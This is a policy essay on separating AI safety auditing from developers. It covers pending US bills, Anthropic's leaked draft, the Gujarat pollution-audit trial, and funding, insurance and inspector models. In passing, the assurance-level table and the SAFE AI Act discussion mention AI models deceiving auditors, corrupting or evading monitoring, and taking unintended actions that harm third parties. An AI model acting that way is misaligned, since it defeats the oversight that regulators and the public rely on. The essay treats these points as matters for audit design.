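No federal law yet gives anyone outside an AI company a general power to approve or refuse a release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them is the revised FRONTIER Act, whose earlier version relied on licensed private verifiers.

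Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to aircraft certification, because it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The company would presumably still produce much of the evidence. But the regulator could delay the release by refusing to decide until the developer filled any gaps, whereas the missing evidence in Britain's test of GPT-5.5 caused OpenAI no delay.

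The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Permanent evaluators could address the weakness that the 737 MAX exposed, because they could learn of a problem from the engineers as well as from the company's submissions. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers may have released several more generations of models by then.

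Like the FAA, a federal AI regulator would have difficulty finding expert staff, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the most advanced models. If Congress gave it too few staff, it would be under pressure to hand the checking back to developers. Its approval would still provide some assurance, but the 737 MAX shows that approval can provide much less than it appears to.

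### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has tried to shape these rules directly. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

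Aircraft certification puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas the court test would put it on the government. Suppose that testing leaves a 5% chance that a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe, and nobody can narrow the estimate. A regulator with the power of approval could require better evidence before the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court to stop the release, and a 5% chance of disaster at some unknown date might not count as an imminent risk. The developer would also hold most of the evidence the government needed to win, so a developer that tested its model less thoroughly would be harder to stop.

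A company that helps write the rules for checking its own products has the same conflict of interest as one that runs its own tests, even though companies in every regulated industry lobby over the rules and lawmakers need their technical advice. The effects can also last much longer than a single release. The draft's confidentiality made this worse, because people who would have objected had no chance to do so until Politico published it. Anthropic could still argue that a high bar protects companies from officials who want to block a model for political reasons, and its dispute with the Pentagon gives it some cause to worry.

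## Ways to separate the roles and what they would cost

In nearly every study of real audits, the client chose and paid the auditor, so researchers could not see the effects of a different arrangement. Four economists tested one in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure factory pollution.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. To keep auditors independent, the scheme limited audit firms to three years in a row with the same client and each team to 15 plants a year, and it allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

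*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one typically cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

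The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

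Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants risked the most from honest audits because the regulator punished large violations most severely. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

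The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with random rechecks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. A government that copied only the central pool could not assume it would get an 80% improvement.

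According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its official guidelines in 2015. (J-PAL is a research network to which the four economists belong.)

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make audits more honest, but AI models are harder to audit than chimneys. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, and a second evaluator can rerun a hacking test on an AI model, but nobody can remeasure the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while AI has perhaps a dozen well-known evaluators, many of them specialists. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not test how companies would react to paying for it.

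### Five ways to divide the work

The main proposals for AI divide the work differently. Some leave details open, so parts of this table describe the most likely arrangement.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter private audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Usually the developer | The developer for lighter audits, someone else for the deepest | The auditor and the developer, with redactions | The developer |
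| A common fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Not settled | The developer |
| Licensed verifiers (the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time | The developer, unless the government issues an emergency order |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer and the developer, unless a law requires publication | The developer, if it can get insurance |
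| Public inspectors on site | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | Either side, depending on the law |

### Independence rules and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
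|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
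| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, an auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so a developer that ran five tests and reported only the best one would probably not be caught. An AAL-2 auditor, one level up, repeats a sample of the company's own tests and reads its internal records, which gives a good chance of finding the other four.

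The proposed independence rules resemble those for financial auditors but make some allowances for the small size of the field. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any shares they own. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing and limit how much they rely on any one client, though that limit might have to be looser than in financial auditing. People who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

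Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An auditor who asked for the missing material could often tell whether the company was withholding a bad result or a legitimate secret. This would fix one weakness in the theory that companies disclose their results because outsiders treat silence as a bad sign.

The largest gap in the proposal is payment. It would require funding from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, so developers could keep paying for the audits that are feasible now. The paper calls for progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and the Illinois audit law still leaves developers to choose and pay their auditors.

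### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. When they proposed this in July 2025, it came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for assessors, and choose and pay them. No assessor could stay with one company indefinitely.

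Suppose three developers spend $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion a year on AI. A 0.05% levy raises $30 million from the first, $15 million from the second and $5 million from the third, for a total of $50 million. The fund draws lots to assign an evaluator to each developer and pays $8 million for each year-long review, or $24 million for all three. Having other evaluators repeat a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, costs about $5 million more. The remaining $21 million or so can pay for new tests and for training more evaluators.

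An evaluator in this example earns $8 million whether its report is favorable or unfavorable, and the developer can't prevent it from getting another assignment. If the three developers hired evaluators directly, an evaluator that worked for all three would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them.

The fund would still depend on developers. The largest one provides 60% of the money in the example, and if contributions were voluntary, it could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, although developers could still lobby together for a lower rate. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could start the fund and provide its initial funding. That would be quick, but it would give the companies a say in the rules before the fund had any independence.

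A lottery also works less well when assessors have different skills. The fund could draw lots separately for biology, hacking and deceptive behaviour, but each draw might then have only two or three candidates. A developer could guess its likely evaluators and try to stay on good terms with all of them. This would still be better than letting the developer choose. The fund would also need enough political support to survive. Congress considered a board to assign credit raters, but the SEC never created it.

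### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield has proposed regulatory markets, in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The government wouldn't have to write detailed technical rules, but it could hold the private regulators to account if they failed. According to Weil, supporters think private specialists would understand AI better than officials do and could update their methods faster.

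Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, has turned a related proposal into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities, but the builder would typically still choose and pay the tester.

California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have let the state attorney general accredit private standard-setters. A developer that met their standards could have earned protection from lawsuits over harm its models caused. That protection would have made a certificate from a lenient standard-setter more valuable. It would also have reduced the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the few selfish reasons developers have to be careful. The bill failed in the latest session.

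Connecticut's pilot is more cautious. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Developers would therefore still have some reason to want an accurate assessment.

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July, though its sponsors have since revised it. The July version's strictest rules applied to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their protections were adequate. This requirement goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a developer followed its own rules.

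To reduce the developer's influence, the verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

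The bill's standard for adequate protection is much less reassuring, because a model would meet it if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and the developer would have the most information about both. The standard is so loose that a verifier wanting to keep its client could easily favor the developer without saying anything false.

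Weil's objection to verifiers whom developers choose and pay applies to this bill too. Fathom answers, as supporters usually do, that the government can revoke a bad verifier's licence. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the bill addresses serious dangers while remaining flexible as AI changes.

The July text makes the supporters' answer somewhat more convincing. It requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. But officials would still need the expertise that Weil thinks they lack. And if only three verifiers had licences, officials might hesitate to close one, as they did with the large accounting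 firms.

The office that licenses verifiers could also assign them to developers and collect their fees. This simple change would answer much of Weil's objection. Developers would still pay, but verifiers would no longer have to please them to get work.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. A rating agency earns its fee even if its rating proves wrong, but an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. If it overestimates the risk, a rival can offer the developer a lower premium. The insurer therefore has a reason to assess the risk accurately, whatever the developer would prefer.

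Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion. A $1 million audit is worth buying if it leads to changes that cut the chance of a full payout by more than 0.1 percentage points. The insurer can also charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. If the law forbids developers to operate without insurance, a developer that no insurer will cover could not legally operate.

Brundage and colleagues likewise call insurers natural clients for auditors. They have some stake in the idea, because two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), that company also helps fund the institute Miles Brundage founded, as do Fathom and some current and former employees of AI developers. These ties don't invalidate the argument, but they show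 how hard it is to find an expert on AI auditing who is independent of everyone involved.

Insurance should work best for frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty code that damages customers' systems, because insurers can learn from the claims and adjust their prices. But they don't have enough data yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers adding AI exclusions to their policies, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents so that insurers can estimate how often losses occur and how large they are.

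The approach fails for the largest catastrophes. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $50 billion. But an insurer with $50 billion in capital can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million, a hundredth of the harm it is supposed to price. It has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one that would do a hundred times more damage. A law requiring $5 trillion of cover would not help if nobody could provide it.

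CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on paying for nuclear accidents. A backstop could compensate victims if the government was still able to pay after the disaster, but it would not make insurers more careful about the losses taxpayers covered. The government could charge each developer a fee that reflected its risk, but it would then have to assess that risk itself. Insurance can therefore supplement a safety regulator but can't replace one.

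### Inspectors on the public payroll

A government could also place its own staff inside AI companies, as bank supervisors do at banks and as the SAFE AI Act would require. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Such inspectors don't depend on the company for funding or permission to enter.

The small number of developers makes government assessment more practical. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are roughly five leading AI companies, and thinks that having governments assess them could be faster than building a private industry from scratch, and more independent. Ten inspectors at each company would make a staff of 50. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million by early 2026.

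A requirement for government assessment is only as effective as the agency that carries it out, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. An agency that couldn't keep up with new models might hand the checking back to developers, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Inspectors who spend years in one office may also grow too close to its staff, but rotating them, like rotating auditors, brings in newcomers who know less about the company.

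### What separation would cost

The main difficulty is finding people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in AI safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people in total. Money is probably the smallest problem, since a leading developer could easily afford even several million dollars a year for a deep audit.

Many experts also own shares in AI developers, often because they used to work for one. Excluding them all could leave too few people to do the audits, and they can't always sell, because shares in a private company have no ready market. Anthropic's stock market listing should make it easier for its former employees to sell. A regulator could reasonably set stricter rules on share ownership as more developers go public. Until then, keeping shareholders out of lead roles is a sensible compromise, though it gives little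 protection if a shareholder does the crucial technical work.

Giving more people access to a developer's secrets also increases the danger of a leak. Assigning evaluators randomly and rotating them regularly would increase that danger further, because each new team learns how another company trains its models and may later work for a rival. An evaluator that stays with one developer for ten years is a smaller security risk but is more likely to become too friendly with it.

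Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the developer's premises and dividing the material so that few people see all of it. Technology may eventually help too. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system designed to let both sides protect their secrets during a test, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

Outside checks need not delay every release by months if most of the work is finished before a launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's management and security, once or twice a year. A new model would trigger a narrower review, and automated monitoring would cover what changes from day to day.

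The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a report from a verifier every six months but let developers release models without waiting for one, which avoids delay. However, successive models can come out only two months apart, so a verifier on that schedule might not report on a model until after its successor was on sale.

Evaluators may also learn less when the developer did not invite them. METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff depended on the company's cooperation. A company that has to accept an assigned evaluator might answer through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. A legal right to see documents helps only if the evaluator knows what to ask for. It would help to give employees protected channels for reporting problems and to keep voluntary assessments alongside compulsory ones. Developers would still need to do their own testing.

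Moving power to a government body also gives developers a new target for lobbying. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, rely on companies for technical advice, or answer to politicians who want faster AI development. Gujarat's regulator failed in a less dramatic way. It distrusted the old audits so much that it had come to review them mostly as a formality, which meant even an honest auditor would have achieved little.

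The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. But within the federal government, only the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and states could not have added their own auditing rules. Developers who captured that one office would have faced few other obstacles. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer, so a state could still require an audit that the federal government had chosen not to require.
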